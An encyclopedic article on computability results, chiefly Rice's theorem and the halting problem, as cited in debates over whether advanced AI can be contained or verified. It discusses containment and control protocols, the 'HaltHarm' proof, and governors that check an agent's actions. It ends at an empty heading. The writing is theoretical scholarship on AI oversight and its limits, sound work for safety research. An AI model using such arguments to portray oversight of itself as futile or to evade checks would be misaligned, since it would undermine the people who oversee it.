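# Rice's theorem and the Conant–Ashby theorem in the debate over whether advanced AI can be controlled

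## Control, verification and impossibility proofs

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) cite two mathematical results, Rice's theorem and the Conant–Ashby theorem, as proof that people cannot control advanced AI systems. Rice's theorem, from the theory of computation, states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. The Conant–Ashby theorem, also called the good regulator theorem, comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. A regulator chooses actions to keep a system's outcomes within a narrow range, and the theorem states that the action of a simplest optimal regulator is a function of the system's state.

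Writers disagree about how much follows for AI. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that limits inherent in computing make it impossible to totally contain a machine far more intelligent than any human. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) concludes that the problem of controlling AI cannot be solved and that the best people can hope for is safer AI. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) holds that no algorithm can keep certifying that a truly general AI system is safe as it modifies itself, and that better engineering will not remove this limit.

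Other researchers accept the mathematics but draw weaker conclusions from it. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) argues that Rice's theorem does not settle in general whether people can tell a contained, moral or intelligent machine from one that is not. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) agrees that no procedure can check every possible AI system, but maintains that engineers can build provably aligned systems from parts already proved sound. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) objects that Conant and Ashby's original paper does not strictly show what its title claims.

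Rice published his theorem in 1953, and Conant and Ashby published theirs in 1970. The containment argument first circulated in July 2016 as a preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a revised version in January 2021. Yampolskiy's paper on controllability came out in 2020. A survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy, *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), listed "uncontainability" as a corollary of Rice's theorem. The papers by Fox and by Melo and colleagues date from 2024, and the one by Virgo and colleagues from 2025. Gumbau Mezquita's paper and three others followed in 2026. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a limit on checking the programs that AI agents write. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, counts undecidability among several obstacles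 to guaranteeing good behaviour. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) recommends that lecturers teach Rice's theorem as a limit on what anyone can promise about "aligned" AI.

### Control, containment, alignment and verification

Control is the ability of people to make an AI system do what they want and to prevent it from doing what they do not want. The literature has no agreed definition, and Yampolskiy collected more than thirty before offering his own, which frames control as the problem of how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He also distinguishes four kinds of control, using a self-driving car as an example. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately when the passenger tells it to, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it drives on to a rest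 stop because the passenger probably wants a restroom. Under delegated control, it does not wait for an order and stops at a gym because it has calculated that the passenger would benefit from a workout. Delegated control does not meet the first definition above, because the passenger no longer decides anything.

Containment means preventing an AI system from taking harmful actions in the world. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some strategy blocks its harmful actions and allows the rest, so burying every computer in concrete would not count. Fox instead calls a machine contained if it never leaks dangerous information, either in its output or while computing it.

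Alignment is agreement between what an AI system does and what people intend or value. Großmann, following the philosopher Iason Gabriel, points out that the target might be people's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values, and that these can diverge. A proof needs a more exact definition, so Melo and colleagues assume a "judge", a function J that takes an input i and an output o and returns true or false. A model M is aligned if J(i, M(i)) is true for every input i. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a judge that captures what people want. Their theorem concerns only inner alignment, which is the problem of whether the model satisfies the judge.

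Verification means establishing that a system has a stated property, and a verifier is a procedure that checks whether it does. In the notation above, a verifier for alignment would take the code of M and J and determine, correctly and in finite time, whether M satisfies J on every input.

A household water tank with an electric pump shows how these notions differ. Suppose a ten-line program runs the pump from a sealed unit with no switch, and an engineer has proved that the program always shuts the pump off before the tank overflows. The household has a verified program but no control over it, because the pump refills the tank even when they want it empty for cleaning. Now suppose a supplier replaces the unit with one that runs a million lines of unchecked code but has a dial for the water level and a mains switch, both of which work whatever the code does. The household now has control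 without verification, because they can set the level they want and cut the power when the water rises too far. An overflow pipe leading to the garden would contain the water under either program. Either program would also be aligned if it happened to keep the water where the household wanted it, whether or not anybody had verified this or could change it.

The distinctions hardly matter for very simple systems. Yampolskiy gives the example of a fixed tic-tac-toe program, which people can verify from its source code and control in every sense. The dispute is about very complex systems.

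### Programs, Turing machines and decidability

A program is a finite list of instructions. Given an input, it either eventually stops or runs forever. To prove anything about all programs, mathematicians need a fixed definition of what a program can do. The usual one is the Turing machine, which the British mathematician Alan Turing introduced in 1936.

A Turing machine has an unlimited tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol, and a head that sits over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of finitely many states. At each step the head reads the symbol under it, and a finite table of rules uses that symbol and the current state to determine which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. In the modern version, some entries in the table make the machine halt.

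A Turing machine's table of rules is finite, so anyone can write it out as a string of symbols and put it on another machine's tape. A universal Turing machine takes the description of any Turing machine T, followed by an input for T, and produces the same result T would. An ordinary computer similarly runs whatever software its owner installs. A program can therefore take another program, or even its own code, as input.

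The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that a person could compute by following a fixed procedure with pen and paper. Nobody can prove this, because "a fixed procedure" is an informal idea. Fox cites Turing's description of the thesis as lying "between a theorem and a definition".

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question asked about every member of a set of inputs. The problem is decidable if some algorithm always halts and gives the right answer for every input. "Is this whole number prime?" is decidable, because a computer can try every smaller divisor. A problem is undecidable if no such algorithm exists. Only questions about infinitely many cases can be undecidable. For one case, or a finite list of cases, there is always an algorithm with the right answers written into it, even if nobody knows which algorithm that is.

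### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Running the program answers the question only when the answer is yes. Pérez-Acle compares this to watching a kettle, since waiting can confirm that it boils but not that it never will. One of his examples is a program that searches the even numbers for one that is not the sum of two primes. If such a program starts at four and stops only when it finds one, it halts exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, open since the eighteenth century, is false. A general method for predicting halting would settle that conjecture and many others.

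No general method can determine whether any given program will halt. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) sets out the standard proof by contradiction.

1. Suppose there is a program H that always stops and that correctly reports, for any program p and any input x, whether p halts on x.
2. Use H to write a new program q, which takes a program p as its input. First q runs H to find out whether p halts when its input is p's own code. If H reports "halts", q goes into an endless loop. If H reports "does not halt", q stops at once.
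3. Run q on its own code. If H reports that q halts on q, then q loops for ever. If H reports that q does not halt on q, then q stops. H is wrong either way.
4. This contradicts the supposition that H is always correct, so there is no such program H.

The program q depends on H. For each candidate H, the proof gives a program that H misclassifies, but it does not give a single program that every candidate misclassifies, and some other procedure may classify q correctly. Alfonseca and colleagues explain in their glossary that the result means not every program's halting is predictable, rather than that no program's is.

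Textbooks usually credit the proof that the halting problem is undecidable to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu found that the word "halt" does not occur there. The problems Turing proved undecidable include a closely related one, whether a program ever prints a given symbol. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958.

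The printing question also illustrates reduction, the method behind most later results, including most proofs that verifying AI is undecidable. A reduction proves that one problem is at least as hard as another by turning each case of the second into a case of the first. Here, any program p can be rewritten so that it never prints the symbol # while it works and prints # just before it halts. Given an input x, the rewritten program prints # exactly when p halts on x. An algorithm for the printing question would therefore also decide the halting problem. No algorithm can do that, so the printing question is undecidable too.

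### What an impossibility theorem states

An impossibility theorem has hypotheses that define the objects and methods it covers, a quantifier that sets how many cases a method must handle, and a conclusion that no such method exists. For example, Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no construction with compass and unmarked straightedge divides every angle into three equal parts. The hypotheses matter because a ruler with two marks makes the task possible, and the word "every" matters because a right angle is easy to trisect with the permitted tools.

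The halting theorem has the same structure. For programs with no limit on running time or memory, no algorithm can correctly decide whether the program halts for every pair of program and input. The theorem does not include the claim that there is a program for which no procedure works, though the two claims are easy to confuse.

Pérez-Acle proves a result of this kind about AI. In his setting, a gatekeeper must decide from the code whether a program written by an AI assistant may run. He assumes that the programming language can express any computation, that the rules judge a program only by its visible behaviour, and that every verdict needs finite evidence that a machine can check. Under these assumptions, he proves that no pair of rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones, can sort all programs exactly according to a rule such as "never perform the forbidden operation".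 He notes that the theorem gives no probability of harm, does not imply that AI agents now in use fail, and does not make gatekeeping hopeless.

People also use "impossible" more loosely. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who distinguishes a mathematical proof of impossibility "conditional on specified axioms" from the remark "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky adds that anyone who calls a friendly AI theoretically impossible is making a claim about every possible design for a mind, which a single counterexample would refute. Yampolskiy states that he aims to show the mathematical kind of impossibility in his paper.

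### Bridging premises

Applying a theorem about Turing machines to a particular AI system requires assuming that the system and the task of controlling it satisfy the theorem's hypotheses. A bridging premise is an unproved assumption of this kind, which links a theorem about abstract objects to a claim about real AI systems. The Church–Turing thesis is a widely accepted bridging premise, while others are specific to AI. Alfonseca and colleagues explicitly assume that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine. Gumbau Mezquita likewise assumes that a general intelligence must be able to express general computable functions.

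An argument from Rice's theorem to the conclusion that people cannot control advanced AI needs several premises of this kind. In outline it runs:

1. No algorithm decides, for all programs, whether the function a program computes has a given non-trivial property.
2. Advanced AI systems are programs of the kind the theorem covers, and people who want to check one are in the position of someone facing an arbitrary program.
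3. Being safe is a non-trivial property of the function that such a system computes.
4. People control a system only if they have an algorithm that decides beforehand whether it is safe.
5. Therefore people cannot control advanced AI systems.

Line 1 is the theorem, and lines 2 to 4 are bridging premises. Fox, for instance, disagrees with Alfonseca and colleagues about line 3. He suspects that whether a machine is contained depends partly on how it carries out its computation, which Rice's theorem does not cover.

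Applying the Conant–Ashby theorem to AI control also requires bridging premises: that the people overseeing an AI system are a regulator in the theorem's sense and the system is what they regulate, that good enough control has to be optimal as the theorem defines it, and that a "model" in the theorem is the kind of understanding people would lack.

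## What Rice's theorem says and how it is proved

Rice's theorem is about the functions that programs compute. The function of a program p, written φₚ, pairs each input with p's output and has no value where p runs for ever. Mathematicians call φₚ a partial function because it may have no value for some inputs. A partial function is computable if some program computes it.

> Let C be a set of partial computable functions. The set of programs that compute a function in C is decidable only if C is empty or contains every partial computable function.

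The two exceptions are the trivial properties. If C is empty, an algorithm can answer "no" for every program, and if C contains every partial computable function, it can answer "yes". For any other C, every algorithm fails on at least one program.

Rice's theorem applies, for example, to the property "never outputs the string X", where X might be a secret password. Here C is the set of functions that never take the value X. A program that outputs "ok" on every input computes a function in C, and a program that outputs X on every input computes one outside C. The property is therefore non-trivial, so no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever output X.

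Rice (1953) stated the result for sets of numbers in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. He proved that no general method can decide whether the set of all outputs a program produces across its inputs has a given property, if some such sets have that property and others lack it. Both his version and the modern one cover "never outputs X", because this property depends only on which outputs occur.

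Rice's theorem holds for any model of computation whose programs an algorithm can translate into Turing machines and back, as Dantsin and Wolpert (2024) state in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*. They prove that idealised recurrent neural networks, which do arithmetic on lists of numbers and may run for ever, are one such model. It follows that no algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether it is robust against small changes of input. These idealised networks have unlimited memory, which no physical network has.

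### Semantic and syntactic properties

A semantic property of a program depends only on what the program computes, not on how its code is written. If two programs compute the same function, either both have the property or neither does. Every computable function has infinitely many programs, since a programmer can always add instructions that do not change the output.

Fox calls a property syntactic if it can differ between two programs that compute the same function. Besides the text of the code, Fox counts running time and memory use as syntactic, because a slow program and a fast one may give identical answers.

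| Property of a program | Semantic? | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Never outputs X on any input | Yes | No |
| Halts on every input | Yes | No |
| Has at most 100 states | No | Yes |
| Halts within a million steps on input 5 | No | Yes |
| Writes the symbol # at some point while working | No | No |

The 100-state example comes from Gumbau Mezquita. Some machines have at most 100 states and others have more, so the property is non-trivial, but anyone can check it by counting the machine's states. Rice's theorem does not apply because a machine with 100 states and a machine with 101 can compute the same function. The last row of the table shows that syntactic properties are not always decidable. Whether a machine ever writes # is not a semantic property, since the machine may later erase it, but the reduction given earlier for the printing question shows that it is undecidable.

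### Proof by reduction from the halting problem

Suppose that a verifier V reads the code of any program, always halts, and correctly determines whether the program ever outputs X. The following steps would turn V into an algorithm for the halting problem.

1. Take any program p and any input x.
2. Write a new program t that ignores its own input, runs p on x, and outputs X if that run ends.
3. If p halts on x, then t outputs X on every input. If p runs for ever on x, then t never gets past running p, so it never outputs anything.
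4. Give the code of t to V, without running t. V answers "outputs X" if p halts on x, and "never outputs X" if p does not.
5. This procedure would decide, for every p and x, whether p halts on x. No algorithm can do that, so V does not exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues use the same construction with a harmful action in place of X.

The proof for an arbitrary property needs one more step, which popular versions often skip. When p runs forever, t computes the nowhere-defined function, which has no value on any input. This function is partial computable, since a program that loops on every input computes it, so it either has the property or lacks it. It has the property "never outputs X", because a program with no outputs does not output X. t therefore had to output X once p halted, so that it would lack the property in that case. If t had output "ok" instead, it would have had the property whether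 or not p halted, and V's answer would not have shown whether p halts.

For a general set C, the proof therefore begins by asking whether the nowhere-defined function belongs to C.

- If it does, choose a program b whose function is outside C. Such a program exists because C does not contain every partial computable function. Let t run p on x and then run b on t's own input. If p halts on x, then t computes the same function as b, which is outside C. If p does not halt, t computes the nowhere-defined function, which is in C.
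- If it does not, choose a program b whose function is in C, which exists because C is not empty, and build t in the same way. The function t computes is now in C exactly when p halts on x.

In both cases a verifier for C would decide the halting problem. Textbooks often shorten the proof by assuming that the nowhere-defined function lacks the property. If the function has the property, they use the opposite property instead. This works because swapping the answers of a verifier for one property gives a verifier for its opposite.

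In *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem*, Brossard (2026) starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether a given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians proved in 1970 that no algorithm can answer this for every equation. For each equation, Brossard builds two programs that both search for a solution. If they find one, the first goes on to behave like a program with the property being checked, and the second like a program without it. If there is no solution, both search forever and compute the same function, so a correct verifier must give the same answer for both. The verifier's answers therefore differ exactly when the equation has a solution, so a correct verifier would solve Hilbert's tenth problem. Brossard checked the argument with Rocq, software that verifies each step of a proof.

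Brossard aims for a proof that is valid in a stricter logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. The ordinary proof has no gap here, because anyone who assumes that V exists can run V on a program that loops on every input, and V's answer shows which case applies.

### Proof by self-reference

Rice's theorem also has a proof that does not use the halting problem. It relies on Kleene's recursion theorem, which implies that a programmer can write a program that obtains a copy of its own code and then uses the copy as data. This may seem circular, because the code would have to contain itself, but an instruction in English can do something similar:

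> Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction, including the part in quotation marks. A program can reproduce its own code by the same trick.

Now suppose again that V is a verifier for "never outputs X". Write a program d that does the following on every input.

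1. It obtains its own code.
2. It runs V on that code. This step always ends, because V always halts.
3. If V answers "never outputs X", d outputs X. If V answers "outputs X", d outputs "ok".

If V answers that d never outputs X, then d outputs X on every input. If V answers that d outputs X, then d outputs only "ok". V is wrong about d in both cases, so no verifier is right about every program.

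The argument works for any non-trivial property. Given a program a that has the property and a program b that lacks it, d can be written to run b if V classifies d as having the property, and a otherwise. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) identifies three ingredients in this proof: d's ability to run either a or b, to choose between them, and to access its own code. The nowhere-defined function needs no special treatment, because d always runs a or b.

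As in the halting proof, each verifier fails on a program built from its own code, and a different verifier may classify d correctly.

### Confirming a violation and confirming its absence

If a program outputs X on some input, a search can establish this by working in rounds. In round n, it runs the program on the first n inputs for n steps each. If the program outputs X on the 40th input after 7,000 steps, the search finds this in round 7,000. Rounds are necessary because the program might run forever on the first input and output X on the second, so a search that finished each input before starting the next would never reach the second. Rice's paper includes the general theorem that an algorithm can list every program whose outputs include a given number.

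If the program never outputs X, the search never ends, and no number of rounds can rule out X appearing in the next one. For example, suppose a program searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and outputs X if it finds one. If the conjecture is true, the program never outputs X, but we can't establish that by running it, however long we wait.

No procedure can confirm, for every program that never outputs X, that it never does. If one existed, it could be run alongside the search for a violation. One of the two would always finish, so together they would form a verifier, which Rice's theorem rules out. This is an instance of Post's complementation theorem, which *Beyond the Turing threshold* (2026) states as follows: if an algorithm can confirm membership of a set, the set is decidable exactly when an algorithm can also confirm non-membership. Rice reached the same conclusion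 differently. He proved that no algorithm can confirm a non-trivial property that holds when a program has no outputs, and "never outputs X" is such a property.

The same reasoning limits formal proofs. If a formal system proves only true statements and a computer can check its proofs, then at least one program never outputs X but the system cannot prove this. Otherwise, a computer could confirm that each such program never outputs X by going through all possible proofs in order, but no procedure can confirm this for every such program. Gumbau Mezquita uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to reach a similar conclusion about AI safety, that some systems will be safe although a given formal framework cannot prove it.

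For many properties, such as "halts on every input", no general method can confirm either that a program has the property or that it lacks it. Watching a program halt on a million inputs does not show that it will halt on the next one, and watching it run for a year on one input does not show that it will run forever.

### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem still allows a proof that a particular program never outputs X. Suppose a program counts the letters in its input and outputs the total in digits. Its outputs contain only digits, so it never outputs the word "launch" for any of its infinitely many possible inputs. Rice remarked that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". Fox gives the example of NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Researchers have proved that many individual problems belong to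 NP, even though no algorithm can decide in general whether a program solves a problem in that class.

The theorem also does not rule out deciding what a program does in its first N steps. To find out whether a program outputs X within a million steps on input 5, one can run it on that input for a million steps. This property is syntactic, since another program might compute the same function more slowly and so lack it. Such a check can even cover all inputs. A Turing machine's head moves one cell per step, so it can reach only a limited part of the tape in N steps, and only finitely many inputs need checking. However, their number grows exponentially with N, and the check does not cover what happens after step N.

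Another way around the theorem is to accept only programs written in a restricted language. The language might require every program to end with a routine that compares the output with X and replaces it with "ok" if they match. No program in this language ever outputs X, and a checker only has to confirm that the routine is there and that nothing bypasses it. The language excludes many harmless programs, but a programmer can make any of them acceptable by adding the routine. Researchers disagree about how far AI developers could use this approach.

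Rice proved that the difficulty remains even in a language in which all programs halt. Given any program p and input x, one can write a program that, on input n, runs p on x for n steps, then outputs X if p has halted and "ok" otherwise. This program halts on every input, and it outputs X on some input if and only if p halts on x. A verifier that could tell whether an always-halting program ever outputs X would therefore decide the halting problem. Rice noted that the result also holds for primitive recursive functions, which are those that programs can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before each loop starts.

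Such a restriction does make some other questions decidable. If every program in the language halts, you can find out whether one outputs X on input 5 by running it. The same question is undecidable in an unrestricted language. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015) characterises exactly which properties of primitive recursive functions an algorithm can decide, and which it can confirm when they hold.

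### Program analysis and "don't know"

A verifier can also avoid the theorem's limit by sometimes returning "don't know". Such a verifier is sound if it never approves a program that lacks the property, and complete if it approves every program that has it. A verifier that returns "don't know" for every program is sound but useless, so the usefulness of a sound verifier depends on how many of the programs with the property it can approve.

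No sound verifier that always halts can clear every safe program, meaning every program that never outputs X. Let W be a verifier that always halts and answers "never outputs X", "outputs X" or "don't know", and whose definite answers are always right. Let e be a program that runs W on e's own code, outputs X if W answers "never outputs X", and outputs "ok" otherwise. Either definite answer would be wrong, so W must answer "don't know". But then e outputs "ok" on every input and never outputs X. Anyone who knows that W is sound can conclude from this that e is safe, although W cannot clear it. An engineer could add e to a list of approved programs, but the improved verifier would still fail to clear some other safe program.

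Automatic tools for checking programs must therefore fall short somewhere. Cousot, in *Abstract Interpretation*, gives three ways in which they can do so:

- The tool may fail to terminate. The search for X described above is never wrong when it reports a violation, but it runs for ever on a safe program.
- The tool may be unsound. A tester that tries a thousand inputs and then approves the program always finishes, but it may approve a program that outputs X on an input it did not try.
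- The tool may be incomplete. It always finishes and never approves a bad program, but it raises false alarms about some good ones.

Testing can find errors in a program, but it cannot show that there are none. Møller and Schwartzbach explain in *Static Program Analysis* that analyzing a program without running it can cover all possible executions and give guarantees about them, if the analysis uses the right kind of approximation.

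Cousot describes abstract interpretation, a general method for building such approximations. The analyser replaces exact values with a simpler description that is guaranteed to include them. Suppose a program takes a whole number that is at least 0, doubles it and adds one. An analyser that tracks only ranges starts with "at least 0". Doubling leaves this range unchanged, and adding one gives "at least 1". After these two steps, the analyser can conclude that the program never outputs 0 for any of its infinitely many inputs.

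If X is 4, the range "at least 1" includes it, so the same analyser raises a false alarm. A second analyser that tracks whether numbers are odd or even would clear the program, because doubling gives an even number and adding one makes it odd. Together the two analysers clear more programs than either does alone, but there will always be safe programs they do not clear.

Type systems involve a similar trade-off. Many programming languages use them to reject faulty code before it runs. A type system might reject a program that adds a number to a piece of text, for example. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) notes that type systems in practical use are sound but not complete, so they reject some programs that would have run without error. One example is a function that applies its input to itself. Programmers usually respond by rewriting the program in a form that the checker accepts, which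 does not require solving an undecidable problem.

Incomplete analysers can still produce few false alarms in practice. Cousot reported in 2008 that industry was already using analysers that produced few or none, each designed for a specific family of programs and properties. *Software is infrastructure* also describes "soundy" analyses, which are sound for most features of a language but deliberately ignore some that are hard to analyse. Developers accept this gap because it lets the tools handle larger programs, but a clean result then does not prove that the program is free of the error.

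## The argument that harmful behaviour cannot be decided in advance

No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever output X, and the proof works for any X. Alfonseca and colleagues replace X with an action that harms people, and conclude that no algorithm can contain a superintelligence, an agent far more intelligent than the most gifted human. They ask whether experts could be sure of telling the machine's harmful actions from its harmless ones, even if the experts could test it in perfect isolation and write their control strategy in a precise programming language.

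### Harm, Control and HaltHarm

Let R be the machine's program and D its input, which describes the state of the world. The control strategy consists of two functions.

- Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D would harm people, and FALSE if it would not.
- Control(R, D) calls Harm(R, D). It blocks the run if the answer is TRUE and allows it if the answer is FALSE.

To prove that Harm cannot exist, Alfonseca and colleagues use a program called HaltHarm. It takes any Turing machine T and any input I, runs T on I, and then runs HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and finishes in a finite time.

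The proof then follows the one for "outputs X". HaltHarm reaches HarmHumans() only if T halts on I, and running T by itself harms nobody, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world. A correct Harm would therefore return TRUE for HaltHarm and the pair (T, I) exactly when T halts on I, but no algorithm can determine in every case whether a Turing machine halts.

This is their Theorem 1, "The harming problem is undecidable". The proof is a direct reduction from the halting problem and does not use Rice's theorem.

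Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that Harm would have to simulate R on D in isolation, since the check must not hurt anybody. In their abstract, they say containment fails because such simulations are impossible. The proof does not need this claim, because it rules out every algorithm for Harm, including one that only reads the code. Simulation is also possible, although there is no general way to know whether it will finish.

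### From the harming problem to containment

The full argument has more steps than the theorem:

1. No algorithm decides the halting problem. *Proved.*
2. HarmHumans() exists and takes a finite time, and running a Turing machine by itself harms nobody. *Assumed.*
3. No algorithm decides, for every R and D, whether running R on D harms people. *Proved from 1 and 2 (Theorem 1).*
4. Containing a program means blocking it if it would harm people and allowing it otherwise, with the decision made before it runs. *Definition.*
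5. No algorithm contains every program on every input. *Proved from 3 and 4.*
6. A superintelligent program can simulate a universal Turing machine, its input can be anything that such a machine can run, and its programming language has an operation HarmHumans(). *Assumed (Assumption 2).*
7. Containing a superintelligence requires an algorithm that works for every program and every input. *Assumed, but not listed as an assumption.*
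8. No algorithm can contain a superintelligence. *Follows from 5 and 7.*

Their Corollary 3 reads "The containment problem is incomputable". They explain this to mean that no single algorithm solves every instance of the problem (line 5), but their paper's title is justified only if line 8 is true.

Line 5 holds even for a Control function that never calls Harm. If Control always decided correctly, anyone could learn whether a program is harmful by seeing whether Control let it run.

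Line 4 is restrictive because it requires a verdict in advance. A guard that watched HaltHarm and stopped it at the call to HarmHumans() would prevent all the harm the program could do, without predicting whether T halts. But the guard would have to recognise the harmful step, which is easy when the step is labelled HarmHumans() and much harder when it is an email or a chemical recipe.

Line 7 does not follow from line 6. A program R could read the code of any Turing machine from D, simulate it step by step, and show the result on a screen. R can simulate a universal machine. Its programming language may include HarmHumans(), but R never calls that routine. R meets every condition in Assumption 2, yet Harm(R, D) is FALSE for every D, so a one-line function that always returns FALSE is a correct Harm for this R.

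The halting problem would arise for a single fixed R only if R carried out whatever program it found in D, including any call to HarmHumans(). Giving R HaltHarm with different choices of T and I would then reproduce the proof. Alfonseca and colleagues do not assume that R behaves this way. The condition requires obedience rather than intelligence, so an ordinary computer with unlimited memory and a dangerous device attached would satisfy it.

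Alfonseca and colleagues note that people run billions of programs without proof that a phone app will not set off a chain of events that ends in a nuclear launch, yet are confident for all practical purposes that it will not. They consider it unclear whether anyone could be as confident about a superintelligence, and they accept that computability theory cannot answer this question.

### Where Rice's theorem enters

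Alfonseca and colleagues introduce Rice's theorem only after the containment argument, to support the claim that people may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived. They take the theorem to mean that any non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable, and give "harm humans" and "display superintelligence" as examples.

This wording omits the restriction to semantic properties, without which the statement is false, as the example of machines with at most 100 states shows. *Rice's Theorem*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, limits the theorem to properties of the function a machine computes. Yampolskiy, who cites the theorem in a paper on the unpredictability of AI, writes of "non-trivial behavior, such as producing a specific output".

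The omission matters for superintelligence. Suppose two programs give the same brilliant answers, one within a second and the other after a billion years. They compute the same function. If only the fast one counts as superintelligent, superintelligence is not a semantic property and Rice's theorem does not apply to it. It might still be undecidable, but proving this would require a separate argument. Fox objects to the paper on similar grounds. The claim about harm does not depend on Rice's theorem, because Theorem 1 covers it.

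### Approximate answers and restricted programs

In their 2016 preprint, Alfonseca and colleagues called containment impossible. In the 2021 version, they narrowed the claim to "total containment" and conceded that programmers make progress on other undecidable problems, such as verifying source code, by accepting approximate solutions. They write that the best case for containment is an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful.

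The concession could go further, because wrongly allowing a harmful program is far more dangerous than wrongly blocking a harmless one. A sound verifier that blocks every program it cannot prove harmless never allows a harmful one. Rice's theorem implies only that such a verifier will block some harmless programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues reject formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. They argue that it works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. A superintelligence would use a Turing-complete language, one that can express any computable function, and would take the state of the world as its input. They think it would need both to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

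This is a judgement about engineering and does not follow from the theorem. A programmer can, for example, write the letter-counting program in a Turing-complete language and still prove what it will never output. The *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge makes the general point that engineers study particular programs rather than arbitrary ones. This does not settle whether anyone could write such a proof for a superintelligence.

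Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the practical difficulty of containment by comparing it with finding "busy beavers", Turing machines that start on a blank tape, eventually halt, and leave at least as many marks as any other halting machine with the same number of states. When they wrote, the best five-state machine known left 4,098 marks after 47,176,870 steps, and no one had managed to prove that about 40 others run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof and confirmed the five-state record. The general problem is still undecidable, but the collaborators solved a hard finite part of it by finding methods suited to particular machines.

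If harm is defined as a call to HarmHumans(), deciding whether a superintelligence can do harm is no harder than identifying busy beavers, although Alfonseca and colleagues also suppose that it is harder "from a computability point of view". Anyone who could identify the busy beavers for every number of states could solve the halting problem, and could then determine whether a given run ever reaches HarmHumans().

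### Earlier versions of the argument

Critics used undecidability against AI safety proposals well before 2016. Their main target was Eliezer Yudkowsky's hope of building a "Friendly AI" whose designers could prove that it would stay friendly. They argued that Turing's and Rice's results rule out such proofs. In October 2009 the dispute reached SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI. Powell (2009), in *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*, answered that the halting problem is undecidable only for computers with infinite memory.

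Englert, Siebert and Ziegler extended the argument to robot ethics in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014). Some engineers had proposed programming the laws of war into autonomous weapons so that they would behave better than human soldiers. Englert and colleagues responded with variants of the trolley problem, in which somebody must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley. In the early variants, any agent might fail because both choices are bad or because a vital fact is hidden, such as that the switch has rusted in place.

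The last variant is a problem only for machines. A woman who once tried to send a trolley into a group of workers now supplies software for the railway switch, along with its source code. A robot must keep her in custody if the software could ever direct a train onto a track where people are working, and release her otherwise. No algorithm makes the right decision for every program she might supply, even though there is always one right decision, the robot has all the information, and nothing happens by chance.

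The result holds even if her software always responds quickly, in time proportional to the length of its input. The software could run another program for as many steps as its input is long, and send the train to the workers only if that program has halted by then. Rice gave the same reason for languages in which every program halts.

Tests can show that code is dangerous but never that it is safe, so a robot that relied on them would hold an innocent woman forever. She could avoid this by writing simpler code or attaching a proof that the robot can check. Englert and colleagues do not say whether a human guard would do better.

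Three months before the containment preprint, *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) gave an explicit proof from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every agent, whether it obeys a given non-trivial rule of conduct. Jilk describes an agent as a program that alternately acts and receives an observation. A rule sorts every possible history of actions and observations into good and bad, and always leaves the agent at least one good action. An agent obeys the rule if its actions never lead to a bad history. This depends only on which function from histories to actions the agent computes, so Rice's theorem applies. Jilk calls the result unsurprising and notes that Yudkowsky had mentioned the point in 2008.

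Jilk accepts that people could still prove by hand that a particular agent obeys the rule. The proof is easy for an agent that never acts. But for a learning system, it would have to cover everything the system might learn, and programmers would have to repeat it after every change to the code.

Jilk also describes a "deontological governor", a separate program that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would break the rule. The governor only has to evaluate the next action, so it doesn't need to determine in advance whether the agent will ever break the rule, and it can stay the same while the agent learns. However, it needs a rule that an algorithm can apply, and this becomes a problem when the proposed action is to build another AI system. The governor would then have to evaluate all the future behaviour of an arbitrary program. Jilk suggests requiring every successor to carry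 the same governor, but doubts that an algorithm could always tell whether an action installs it properly.

### Systems that modify themselves

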